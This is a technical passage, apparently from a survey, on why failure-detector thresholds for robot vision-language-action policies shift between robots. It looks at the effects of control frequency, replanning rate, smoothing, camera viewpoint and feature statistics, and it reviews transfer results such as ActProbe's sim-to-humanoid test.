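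The effect of control frequency on action chunk magnitude (ACM) depends on what the commands represent. The gripper that moved 4 cm in eight increments of 5 mm had an ACM of 14.1 mm. At twice the frequency, the same movement takes 16 increments of 2.5 mm. A chunk that covers the whole movement then has an ACM of 10 mm, and a chunk of eight commands has an ACM of 7.1 mm. Commands that specify a velocity stay the same size at the higher frequency.

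Dividing the first difference by the time step gives speed, and dividing the third difference by the cube of the time step gives jerk. For smooth motion, these values should agree across frequencies, but the division also amplifies noise. If each commanded position has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the noise in the third difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 mm at any frequency. In the example, that is less than half of the true third difference at 10 Hz and more than three times the true third difference at 20 Hz. Converting to jerk multiplies the noise by eight each time the frequency doubles.

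Noise also affects Gupta's reversal rate, which has no units. Suppose the noise in each position is 1 mm and the hand advances 5 mm per step. Each increment then has a 0.02% chance of pointing backwards. At twice the control frequency, the hand advances 2.5 mm per step and the chance is 3.9%. At four times the frequency, it is 19%. A robot with a higher control frequency could therefore seem to hesitate more while following the same path.

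### How much two plans overlap

Consistency scores need successive plans to overlap, and how long the overlap lasts depends on the control frequency. In Römer and colleagues' setup, the policy predicts 16 commands and executes 8, so successive plans overlap by 8 commands, which take twice as long at 10 Hz as at 20 Hz.

ACC divides the disagreement between plans by the range of motion within their overlap, so the score depends on how long the overlap lasts. Suppose the hand moves steadily at 10 cm per second along one axis and the two plans are 1 cm apart throughout. At 10 Hz, the eight positions in the overlap span 7 cm and the score for that axis is 0.14. At 20 Hz, they span 3.5 cm and the score is 0.29. A threshold of 0.2 would flag the 20 Hz robot but not the 10 Hz one, even though their plans disagree by the same distance.

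Executing more commands before replanning shortens the overlap between the old plan and the new one, and makes the old plan more out of date by the time the new one arrives. Some disagreement is then reasonable, because the new plan uses more recent images. Seligmann and colleagues varied the overlap on two real tasks and found that detection worsened as the overlap shrank, more so for X-VLA than for π0.5. Even a single overlapping command was still somewhat useful for detection. With only one command, the range of motion is zero by definition, so the score is divided by the fixed minimum v_min.

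Some robots leave no overlap between successive plans. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 executes all 16 commands of each chunk, and OpenVLA predicts only one command at a time, so *SAFE* excludes OpenVLA from the STAC comparison. For such policies, Huang and colleagues instead use the squared difference between successive commands. For smooth motion, doubling the frequency divides this value by four if the commands are positions, and by 16 if they are increments. It measures how fast the commands change, so a threshold set on overlapping plans does not apply to it.

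### Smoothing over steps

Many detectors smooth their scores so that one odd prediction doesn't trigger an alarm. ACC's running score keeps 90% of its previous value at each replanning step, so the ten most recent values make up 65% of the total weight. Those ten steps last 2 seconds if the robot replans every 0.2 seconds, but 5 seconds if it replans every 0.5 seconds.

How often a robot replans affects how quickly an alarm sounds. Suppose the running score is 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and a failure makes every new value equal to 1. The running score passes the threshold at the sixth new value, which arrives after 1.2 seconds on the faster replanner and 3 seconds on the slower one.

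The replanning rate also affects false alarms. Suppose both robots go through the same harmless second of replanning during a successful rollout, with new values of 1 for that second only. The faster replanner receives five such values and its running score peaks at 0.47, while the slower one receives two and peaks at 0.27. A threshold of 0.4 set on the slower robot would therefore cause a false alarm on the faster one.

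Matching the weight to the replanning interval solves this particular problem. The slower robot's queries are 2.5 times as far apart, so the weight should be 0.9^2.5, or 0.77. The robot's running score then also peaks at 0.47. FIPER sums over a window of recent replanning steps, so the window length would similarly need to be set in seconds.

The best amount of smoothing may still differ between robots. On a real drawer task, Seligmann and colleagues found that heavier smoothing generally made detection more accurate but later. They used the same smoothing weight for both policies and all tasks, and didn't compare weights across replanning rates.

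### Bands and running totals

A time-varying band applies the wrong limits when the target robot reaches each stage of the task at a different step from the source robot. Suppose scores on the source robot are normally about 1 but rise to 2.5 during the grasp, at step 15. The band might allow scores up to 3 around that step and 1.5 elsewhere. A target robot that makes the same movement with twice as many replanning steps reaches the grasp at step 30, where its normal grasp score of 2.5 exceeds the limit of 1.5, so every successful rollout triggers a false alarm. At step 15 the target robot is still approaching the object, and the limit of 3 may hide a real problem.

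Slower movement causes the same misalignment, even when the control frequency is unchanged. The band also ends at the length of the longest calibration rollout, so the engineer has to decide how to extend it for longer target rollouts. If calibration rollouts stop as soon as the task succeeds, the later part of the band is based only on the slowest ones. Seligmann and colleagues did not use time-varying bands because episode lengths differ greatly in some of their tasks, such as the drawer task.

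Scores that accumulate over time have a related problem. For example, one version of *SAFE* sums the outputs of a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. Training pushes the total towards zero for successful rollouts and towards the number of steps elapsed for failed ones.

If each step of a successful rollout adds 0.05 to the failure score on average, the total is 2.5 after 50 steps and 5 after 100. A constant threshold of 3 would suit a robot whose rollouts last 50 steps but would flag nearly every success on a robot whose rollouts last 100. A time-varying band can follow the growth up to step 50 if each step adds the same amount on both robots. If each step adds 0.06 on the second robot instead, the difference between the totals grows from 0.1 after ten steps to 0.5 after 50. In two successful real-robot rollouts shown in *SAFE*, the total stopped rising once the robot had completed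 the task, so time spent waiting may add less than time spent working.

SAFE's other version uses a recurrent network, and its score is bounded. But the network still updates its memory once per step, so it may respond differently when the steps are shorter.

Elapsed time can also make a detector seem better than it is. In the LIBERO simulator, successful rollouts end when the robot completes the task, while failed ones continue to the step limit, so a score that only counted steps would separate them perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* measures AUROC on LIBERO at the length of each task's shortest rollout. Without such a correction, a detector could learn that a rollout longer than 300 steps is a failure, and then flag every success on a slower robot that needs 400.

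### Correcting for time

A constant threshold doesn't require the stages of the task to line up. Seligmann and colleagues use one for each of their two scores, and Huang and colleagues use one for their failure probability. Using the same threshold on another robot still assumes that the highest score in a successful rollout has the same distribution on both robots, even if the number or size of the scores differs. A constant threshold also can't be tighter during quiet stages, as a band can.

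The measured false alarm rates of constant thresholds vary even on one robot. In Seligmann and colleagues' real-world tests, which used a nominal rate of 5% and 20 calibration rollouts per task, ACC's false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 25%. The highest rate was for π0.5 on the drawer task, where the full VLA-FAIL detector reached 33%. Varying episode length is unlikely to explain the excess, because the calibration rollouts were randomly selected from the same set of successes as the test rollouts. Small samples are a more likely cause, because the threshold at these settings is the highest score among 20 rollouts, and some tests had very few successes left to test it on.

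Huang and colleagues also give their network the time as a fraction of the episode limit, t/(T − 1), where T is the limit in replanning steps. If the source robot grasps at step 15 with a limit of 50, the fraction is 0.31. If the target robot grasps at step 30 with a limit of 100, the fraction is 0.30, which is almost the same. With a limit of 200, the target's fraction would be 0.15, even though the robot behaves the same way.

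This method therefore assumes that limits are in proportion to the time the task takes. Four successful episodes of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in Shen and colleagues' study suggest how far that can be from true:

| Task | Step at which the robot succeeded | Step limit | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a mug under a coffee machine | 209 | 600 | 35% |
| Getting toasted bread | 1,885 | 3,000 | 63% |
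| Boiling a kettle | 1,211 | 1,500 | 81% |
| Reheating a waffle | 1,216 | 4,050 | 30% |

At 35% of the limit, the first and last of these episodes had ended, but the robot was less than halfway through boiling the kettle. Huang and colleagues' network also receives a description of the task, which may help it learn such differences for familiar tasks, but it can't learn how generous the limits will be on a new robot.

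Measuring time in seconds corrects for control frequency and replanning interval without relying on a limit. An engineer can define the band, the smoothing and any running total in seconds, and compute a score at the same fixed interval on each robot, so that both robots have the same number of chances of a false alarm per second. This assumes the robots work at the same speed. If one arm takes 10 seconds to reach the object and the other takes 20, the band is misaligned again, and the slower arm has more chances of a false alarm in each rollout.

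The most direct way to line up rollouts is by task progress, so that one robot's grasp is compared with another's even if they happen at different times. This requires a way to recognise the stage of the task that works equally well on both robots. Any mistakes in recognising the stage will affect the choice of threshold.

### Stall windows that adapt to the policy

Shen and colleagues' RoboHarness-Zero checks progress with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. At each checkpoint, the model uses the camera images to assess whether the current stage has advanced. During an approach, for example, the hand must come at least 2 cm closer to its target. A counter tracks the control steps since the last confirmed progress. When it reaches a limit, called the stall window, an alert prompts the model to review the plan and perhaps reword the instruction. The counter works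 like a failure score, and the stall window is its threshold.

Such judgements are slow and can be wrong. Waiting for the model took up 87% of the running time. An earlier version of the system kept crediting a robot with progress because it was holding a loaf of bread, even after the loaf's intended basket had disappeared from view.

Shen and colleagues developed the system with Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and fixed its stall window at 120 steps for every task. That is 6 seconds at 20 Hz, but the checkpoints are 160 steps apart by default, so an alert usually comes after 8 seconds without confirmed progress.

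The proposal for a new policy is to measure its stall window. The policy first runs alone for 15 episodes on each of 65 single-skill tasks, or 975 episodes. In every successful episode, software finds the longest stretch of steps in which the hand's motion shows no progress. The stall window for a skill is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those stretches, rounded up, so a 95th percentile of 80 steps gives a window of 120. Stages that match no measured skill use a single value calculated from all the successful episodes together.

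This resembles conformal calibration with α = 5%, because each successful rollout contributes only its worst value. However, it lacks the conformal guarantee, because a skill has at most 15 successful episodes and a conformal threshold at 5% needs at least 19. The measurement also identifies pauses from the hand's motion, whereas the running system uses the model to identify them from images, so the two may classify pauses differently.

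The evidence that measured windows help is limited. Shen and colleagues tested four more policies. They describe all four as using windows measured in this way, but according to their results and appendix, only RLDX-1 and WorldDreamer did. GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 used default windows of 62 to 476 steps depending on the skill, and 299 steps for unmatched stages. All four policies completed eight to ten percentage points more of the 50 test scenes with the system than without it, regardless of the kind of window. The study didn't test the system without calibration, and success rates don't measure how often the stall alerts were false.

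These experiments changed the policy within one simulated benchmark, but may not have changed the robot. They show how to measure a waiting time for each policy, and an engineer could do the same for each robot. Copying the number of steps would be riskier because the same number lasts less time at a higher control rate. A window of 120 steps lasts 6 seconds at the original 20 Hz but 2.4 seconds at 50 Hz, so a 3-second pause that was acceptable on the original robot would be long enough to count as a stall.

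## How cameras and robot appearance shift feature-based scores

Two robots can use the same commands at the same rate and still send their policies different images. The cameras may sit in different places, the grippers may look different, and one room may be darker. A detector that computes its score from the policy's internal features picks up all of these differences, including those that don't affect whether the robot succeeds.

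### From image to feature

A VLA's vision model typically cuts each camera image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel image with patches 14 pixels wide gives 256 lists. Later layers combine these lists with each other, the instruction and the robot's own position. The last layer receives one feature vector, called a token, for each command in the action chunk and converts it into that command. By that stage the camera position affects many features a little, so an engineer can't remove its effect by deleting one feature.

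A small camera movement can shift the image by a whole patch. With a 60° field of view, turning the camera by 5° shifts the centre of a 224-pixel image by 17 pixels. Moving the camera 5 cm sideways shifts an object 1 m away by 10 pixels, and mounting a wrist camera 1 cm to one side shifts an object 20 cm away by the same amount.

Software usually resizes images to a fixed size, which hides most differences in resolution but not differences in field of view. A 5 cm cube 1 m away is 10 pixels wide through a 60° lens and 6 pixels wide through a 90° lens. A change in exposure alters the brightness of every patch, and a new tabletop alters most patches. If the gripper fills a quarter of the wrist image, a different gripper alters 64 of the 256 patches in every frame. Smoothing the score over time removes brief spikes but not the constant offset this causes.

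Adding or removing a camera changes the number of patches but not the size of the last layer's input, which depends only on the chunk length and the number of features per token. A detector that uses those features will therefore run without an error message on a robot with one fewer camera, even though none of its calibration rollouts used that camera setup.

### Distance from the training features

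VLA-FAIL's feature-based score is the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), which measures how far the current features lie from those in the data used to finetune the policy. For each token position s, Seligmann and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ_s over that data and the covariance matrix Σ_s, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If f_s is the current feature vector at that position, the score is

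LLMD = max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s).

The small constant λ, set to 10⁻⁶, ensures that the matrix can be inverted. A deviation counts for less in directions where the training features varied a lot.

Suppose a token has 1,024 independent features, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its squared distance from the mean is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,024. If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √2,048, or about 45. If a new camera shifts every feature by 0.3 standard deviations, the average rises by 1,024 × 0.3² ≈ 92, about two standard deviations of the squared distance.

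After the shift, the share of a feature's values more than two standard deviations from the old mean rises only from 4.6% to 5.5%, so no single feature looks unusual. But if each rollout contains just ten independent distances, a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate with the old camera gives a rate of about 96% with the new one.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes the score sensitive to a problem in one part of the plan. If one of 20 tokens has a distance of 1,300 and the rest are at 1,024, the average is 1,038 but the maximum is 1,300. A new camera probably shifts all the tokens at once, and taking the maximum does not protect against that.

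Separate statistics for each token position also improved detection. With X-VLA on a real kitchen task, the area under the precision–recall curve was 1.00 with separate statistics and 0.67 with shared ones. However, separate statistics make the score depend on the robot's control rate, because the tenth token describes a moment one second ahead at 10 Hz but half a second ahead at 20 Hz.

The effect of a shift depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1 in the training data. Raising all 1,024 features by 0.3 then adds only 0.9 to the squared distance, because the training features often rose and fell together. Raising half the features and lowering the other half by 0.3 adds 102.

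A policy trained under changing light may therefore give normal distances in a dim room, while a slight tilt of a camera that never moved during training gives large ones. If the training features didn't vary at all in some direction, only λ limits the distance. With λ = 10⁻⁶, a shift of 0.01 in that direction adds 0.01²/10⁻⁶ = 100.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) points out that Mahalanobis distance assumes the features have a Gaussian distribution. The standard deviation of 45 and the 96% false alarm rate depend on this assumption, but the average of 1,024 and the conformal threshold don't.

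The assumption matters more for what the score can detect. If the training data come from two camera positions, the features may form two clusters with the mean in the empty space between them. Images from a camera halfway between those positions could then have features close to the mean and get a very low score, even though the policy has never seen such images.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) average the cosine distances from the current features to those of the few most similar stored observations from normal conditions, instead of measuring the distance to a single centre. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors, so multiplying all the features by the same factor doesn't change it. By this measure, the halfway camera would be far from both clusters. But the score falls as the number of stored observations grows, because the nearest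 ones are then usually closer. A threshold from a robot with 3,000 demonstrations could therefore be too low for one with 50, even if the cameras were identical.

LLMD's results vary greatly even on one robot. With thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts to give a 5% false alarm rate, it detected every failure on the kitchen task with X-VLA but only 1% of failures with π0.5. The false alarm rates were similar, at 7% and 5% respectively. Seligmann and colleagues warn that with so few rollouts, a single outlier can raise the threshold.

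The fixed noise sample used to compute the features also affects detection performance. Over three noise samples with π0.5 on the same task, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82. An engineer who draws a new noise sample for the target robot would need to recalculate the feature statistics and the threshold.

Finetuning a policy for a new robot also changes the policy's features, so μ_s and Σ_s should be recomputed from the new finetuning data. For a block-stacking task, extracting the features took about an hour and calculating the statistics took another three minutes. Recomputing the statistics brings the average distance over the new training data back to the number of features, but the false alarm rate depends on the highest distance in a successful rollout, which can still change.

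### A trained probe can shift either way

SAFE's score comes from a probe, a small network trained to distinguish the features of successful rollouts from those of failed ones. In the simple case of a linear probe, the score is w·f + b, where f is the feature vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If a new camera shifts the features by Δ, the score changes by w·Δ.

With the same 1,024 independent features and weights of total length 1, the probe's score has a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 0.3 in every feature has a total length of 0.3 × √1,024 = 9.6. The change in each score then depends on the direction of the shift:

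| Direction of the shift | Change in the probe's score | Change in the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Along w | +9.6 standard deviations | +2 standard deviations |
| Opposite to w | −9.6 standard deviations | +2 standard deviations |
| At right angles to w | none | +2 standard deviations |
| Random | typically 0.3 standard deviations up or down | +2 standard deviations |

In the first case the probe would raise an alarm in every successful rollout, and in the second it would miss nearly every failure. A random shift would hardly affect it. The distance rises in all four cases as long as the features vary as much as before. If their variance also fell by 10%, the average distance would drop by 102, more than cancelling the rise.

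The real probe has one or two layers and isn't always linear, so the direction it responds to can change during the task. Whether a particular camera raises or lowers the score therefore has to be measured. Chance patterns in the training data may also affect scores. For example, if most of the failed training rollouts happened in the evening, the probe could learn to associate dim images with failure, and a robot in a darker room would get higher scores for the same behaviour.

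### Unfamiliar images and failing policies

A high score for unfamiliar images is useful when the policy fails on them. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time. Its method, EqC, generates actions by improving each one in small steps, following a learned energy function.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0 with EqC |
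|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 15.8% | 61.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.6% | 39.0% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| Background | 34.8% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 79.4% | 74.3% |

A moved camera makes π0 fail in most attempts, while sensor noise lowers its success rate by only 15 percentage points. A failure detector could therefore do well in a test just by detecting that the camera has moved. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of π0 rollouts with the original and the moved camera. Given the success rates above, a score that only indicates whether the camera has moved would have an AUROC of 0.90, although it contains no information about what the robot is doing. If the detector raised an alarm whenever the camera had moved, it would flag every successful rollout with the moved camera.

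The same score would have an AUROC of 0.74 for π0 with EqC, which copes better with the new viewpoint. A score that detects only sensor noise would have an AUROC of 0.66 with the original π0. A visual change is weaker evidence of failure when the policy handles it better. In the extreme case, the target robot's policy has learned from that robot's own cameras, so the images may be unfamiliar only to a detector calibrated elsewhere.

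Seligmann and colleagues also tested LLMD on LIBERO-Plus, where its area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.87 with X-VLA and 0.64 with π0.5. They report results by task group rather than by type of change, so some of that performance may come from recognising altered images.

EqC's own failure score is the average mismatch, across small steps, between the energy still to be gained before the final action and the amount expected from demonstrations. The system asks a person for help only after several consecutive scores exceed a threshold. This filters out isolated spikes, but a moved camera could raise every score in the rollout.

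Distances between features contain some information about which visual changes matter. Majumdar and colleagues studied a pick-and-place policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. To predict such effects without running the robot, they altered photographs from the start of normal episodes with an image-editing model and counted how many of the edited images had features beyond a threshold.

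The method correctly predicted that the table height would reduce performance more than the person would. Across twelve kinds of change and more than 500 real trials, predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another with a very different architecture.

The threshold in this method has a different purpose from a runtime alarm's. Majumdar and colleagues choose it so that the share of normal observations it flags matches the policy's normal failure rate. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, it flags 35% of normal observations. The same threshold would be wrong for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, even if both policies had the same distribution of distances, because it should then flag 10%.

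Ward and colleagues show that a purely visual change can affect a conformal alarm. Their detector predicts the next camera images and uses its uncertainty about them as the failure score. They trained it on 1,028 normal rollouts of PushT, the simulated block-pushing task. Recolouring the blue block orange or green generally raised the score above its normal range, as did reducing the block's friction.

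The study used all four changes to force failures, so an alarm for an orange block counts as correct. If another policy pushed orange blocks just as well, the same alarm would be false. Ward and colleagues note that the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly hold when sensors drift or the environment changes, and that long deployments may need new thresholds.

### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

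One possible remedy is to include altered scenes when preparing the detector. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this with a SAFE-style probe in *SAFECAST*. They changed the scene, the instruction's wording or both, then reran the policy and recorded the new rollouts. In LIBERO, they added distracting objects and paraphrased the instructions. On a real Franka arm with the DROID dataset's standard hardware, they also used clutter, new objects and different backgrounds.

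The researchers added the altered rollouts to the probe's training data, the calibration data or both. The simulated test used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy, and the real-world test included new tasks, lighting and starting poses. Each cell below gives F1, then ROC-AUC, averaged over 30 random seeds and values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
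|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every rollout | 0.53 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.73 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 |
| SAFE | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Altered rollouts in training | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.67 |

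F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every column, but for π0 on the real arm, every version had a lower F1 than flagging every rollout as a failure. That baseline is high because most of those rollouts failed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate ROC-AUC as the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate at their calibrated thresholds, whereas the usual AUROC uses every possible threshold. A detector that flags everything gives a single point, so its area is 0 instead of the usual 0.5. If the false alarm rate never rises above 40% in the sweep, the area can't exceed 0.4 even when the detector catches every failure. A value of 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that the scores rank rollouts worse than chance, and a higher value may only mean that the thresholds cover a wider range.

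Small differences in this measure deserve little weight. For SAFE with the simulated π0, the area is 0.33 in the main results but 0.44 at the end of the appendix's results for increasing α.

Averages over α up to 0.9 also say little about a practical alarm, which has to keep false alarms rare. The appendix gives F1 at α = 0.05:

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
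|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.845 | 0.857 | 0.153 | 0.594 |
| Altered rollouts in training | 0.890 | 0.929 | 0.413 | 0.731 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration | 0.841 | 0.809 | 0.128 | 0.581 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.914 | 0.863 | 0.244 | 0.641 |

At this setting, adding altered rollouts only to the calibration data lowered F1 in all four cases, while adding them only to the training data raised it in all four. The drop is probably because successes in altered scenes have higher scores, which raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss more failures. Training on altered scenes can teach the probe to ignore changes that don't matter.

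Small samples also limit the real-world results. SAFE had only 14 successful π0 rollouts for calibration, which by the counting argument can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 15 (6.7%). F1 combines false alarms with missed failures, so neither table shows whether the false alarm rate stayed below α.

More visual variety didn't always help. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried three kinds of lighting and three tabletop textures, but pooling these with further rewordings of the instructions generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and simple paraphrases. Results also depended on the measure. Combining visual and language changes gave π0 its best F1 in simulation but its lowest ROC-AUC, 0.28 compared with 0.47 for visual changes alone.

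In another experiment, they trained the probe on simulated rollouts and set its threshold using altered rollouts from the real arm. F1 was 0.52 and ROC-AUC was 0.41, compared with 0.48 and 0.23 for a probe trained and calibrated only on real data. This suggests that a probe can still be useful after a large change in image appearance if its threshold is set using data from the new setting. However, the simulated training set was several times larger, which may account for some or all of the gain.

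All the real-world tests used one type of robot, so they don't show how the probe would respond to a different arm or gripper. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts and may perform worse under changes the altered rollouts don't cover.

### When the camera can't see the failure

A different viewpoint can also hide the evidence of a failure. *RoboVAD* (Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu, 2026) provides a video benchmark for studying this. It contains 1,078 task attempts by a small, human-controlled SO-ARM101 arm, recorded by two fixed cameras at slightly different heights and angles. The recordings include 1,570 errors, such as failed grasps and dropped objects. For each error, annotators marked when it began and ended and how visible it was in the two views.

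Because both cameras filmed the same attempts, a difference between their scores can't come from the robot's behaviour. An engineer could measure the effect of the viewpoint alone by setting a threshold on one view and applying it to the other. The visibility labels would then help separate errors that weren't visible to the second camera from visible errors that the detector missed. A new threshold might help with the visible errors, but only another camera or sensor would help with the others.

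Even without a change of robot, when both the task and the type of error were new, no method on the benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.70 at distinguishing frames that show an error from normal frames.

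## What happened when detectors were moved to other robots and data sources

Differences in commands, timing and images can each make a threshold wrong for a new robot. Researchers have rarely measured how often this happens, because they usually set a new threshold for each robot they test. In the closest experiment to a direct test, Huang and colleagues set ActProbe's threshold on a simulated arm and applied it to a real humanoid, where the detector judged 11 of 24 rollouts correctly. They don't say how many of the 13 errors were false alarms.

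### Most studies recalibrate before they test

ReAP (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), like SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER, was tested with thresholds set on the same robot. It estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images and predicts how the planned action chunk will change that risk. It raises an alarm if either estimate crosses its threshold. The researchers tested it on four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, and on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. They trained a separate monitor for each of these seven settings and set its thresholds with 20 to 50 successful rollouts from the same setting.

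ReAP has a separate threshold for each setting. This makes sense when deploying a detector, but it can't show how a fixed threshold would perform across settings. Swapping the thresholds would mean little anyway, because each setting also has its own scoring network.

To test how well ReAP generalises, Liu and colleagues trained it on seven simulated tasks and tested it on three others, after using rollouts of those three to set new thresholds. Its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 in the main experiment, where it trained on all ten tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that set off no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the thresholds were new, they can't explain the drop. Either the scores separated failures from successes less well on unfamiliar tasks, or those three tasks were harder to judge.

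### From a simulated arm to a humanoid

Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on rollouts of the GR00T policy controlling a simulated Franka arm in RoboCasa, a benchmark of household tasks. They set its threshold using successful rollouts from the same simulator, for a nominal false alarm rate of 15%. They then ran the policy on a Unitree G1-D, a real humanoid with two arms. The robot had to place a yellow pear in a small dish in one task and a milk carton in the other. Each task had 12 trials, with the object in a new position each time.

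Huang and colleagues recorded the trials without running any detector, then checked afterwards whether each detector's score would have crossed its threshold. They counted a judgement as correct if the detector would have raised no alarm during a successful trial, or would have raised one during a failed trial.

They tested two other detectors the same way, again using only the simulator for training and calibration. SAFE-MLP is the multilayer perceptron version of SAFE. STAC-Single is a simplified form of STAC that compares single action chunks instead of batches.

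| Correct judgements | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Both tasks | 11 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| 95% interval for both tasks | 26–67% | 7–42% | 0–21% |

ActProbe did best on both tasks, but it was right about 11 of the 24 rollouts. A detector that ignored the robot could have done better. If at least half the rollouts failed, always raising an alarm would have been right at least 12 times, and if fewer than half failed, never raising an alarm would have been right more than 12 times.

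Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 rollouts succeeded, which is needed to calculate the false alarm rate. If 12 succeeded, ActProbe's 13 errors could include anywhere from one to 12 false alarms, a rate of 8% to 100%. If all 24 failed, there were no successful rollouts in which a false alarm could occur. The reported results therefore can't show whether the false alarm rate stayed within the 15% limit.

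STAC-Single was wrong on 23 of 24 rollouts, probably because nearly all of them ended the same way and it nearly always predicted the opposite. With a mixture of successes and failures, it would have had to raise an alarm in almost every success and miss almost every failure. Most of the rollouts may have failed, since the policy had trained in simulation on a different robot, and STAC-Single's score may have stayed below a threshold that was too high. In that case, the errors in the table are mainly missed failures, and ActProbe detected about half of the failures. If most of the rollouts succeeded instead, ActProbe's false alarm rate was around 50%.

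With so few trials, even the ranking of the detectors is uncertain. ActProbe judged six of the 12 pear-task trials correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 21% to 79% for its accuracy. Across both tasks, it judged six more rollouts correctly than SAFE-MLP. All the detectors judged the same recordings, so the strength of that evidence depends on how often the two were right about the same ones. A sign test, which counts only the rollouts that one of the two detectors judged correctly and the other did not, would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.21.

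Twelve trials of one task are also too few to confirm a 15% limit on false alarms. Even if all 12 were successes and none set off an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

The experiment doesn't show whether the change of robot caused the errors, because the test also moved from a simulator to a real room, the humanoid used its own onboard cameras, and the pear, carton and dish were new. Only the policy stayed the same. Huang and colleagues used no humanoid data to train the probe or choose the threshold, so the means and standard deviations that ActProbe uses to standardise its inputs presumably also came from the simulator. That would leave any difference in command size uncorrected.

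The change of task alone might cause errors. In the simulator, Huang and colleagues replaced ActProbe's task description with one from a different category. With the same robot, AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout fell from 0.83 to 0.49 for tasks that involve opening something, and from 0.82 to 0.40 for coffee-making tasks. For pick-and-place tasks, which the pear and carton tasks resemble, it fell from 0.73 to 0.59. A new instruction is a smaller change than a wrong one, so the wording on the humanoid probably caused a smaller drop, if any.

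### A new policy in the same simulator

Huang and colleagues also applied the probe trained on GR00T to π0.5 in the same benchmark, without retraining it. AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories, again over the first quarter of the rollout. Probes trained on π0.5 itself reached 0.70 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned signs of failure that don't depend on the policy. The results partly support this, since AUROC was above chance (0.5) in every category, but not far above it in the weakest.

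These figures can be used to estimate how well a new threshold could perform, but not whether the original one still worked. If the scores of failures and successes are normally distributed with equal spread, a new threshold set for a 15% false alarm rate over that first quarter would catch about 39% of failures in the best category and 23% in the worst.

In another experiment, which used the same robot throughout, Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to cut short failing attempts while GR00T learned a task by trial and error. At every policy update, they retrained the detector from scratch, partly on recent rollouts, and reset the threshold to the 95th percentile of current successful scores plus 0.02 so that it would not drift as the policy improved.

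### Recordings from fourteen sources

More evidence exists about detectors that assess recordings of finished attempts. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. Each model received the instruction and the recording, then classified the attempt as a success or a failure.

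This is easier than raising an alarm during a rollout, because the outcome may already be visible. The models also don't read the robot's commands, so action units can't affect them directly. They give a yes-or-no answer with no adjustable threshold, but a model that tends towards one answer behaves like a detector whose threshold is too high or too low.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Its results ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the 13 sources that included both successes and failures. The table compares Gemini 3 Flash with Guardian, a model trained specifically to detect robot failures, on six of those sources.

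| Source | Robot | Tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSEMBLE | Franka | Assembly with close contact between parts | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| RoboArena | Franka | Various tasks at several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PhAIL | Franka | Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| UR5-Fail | UR5 | Picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.74 |
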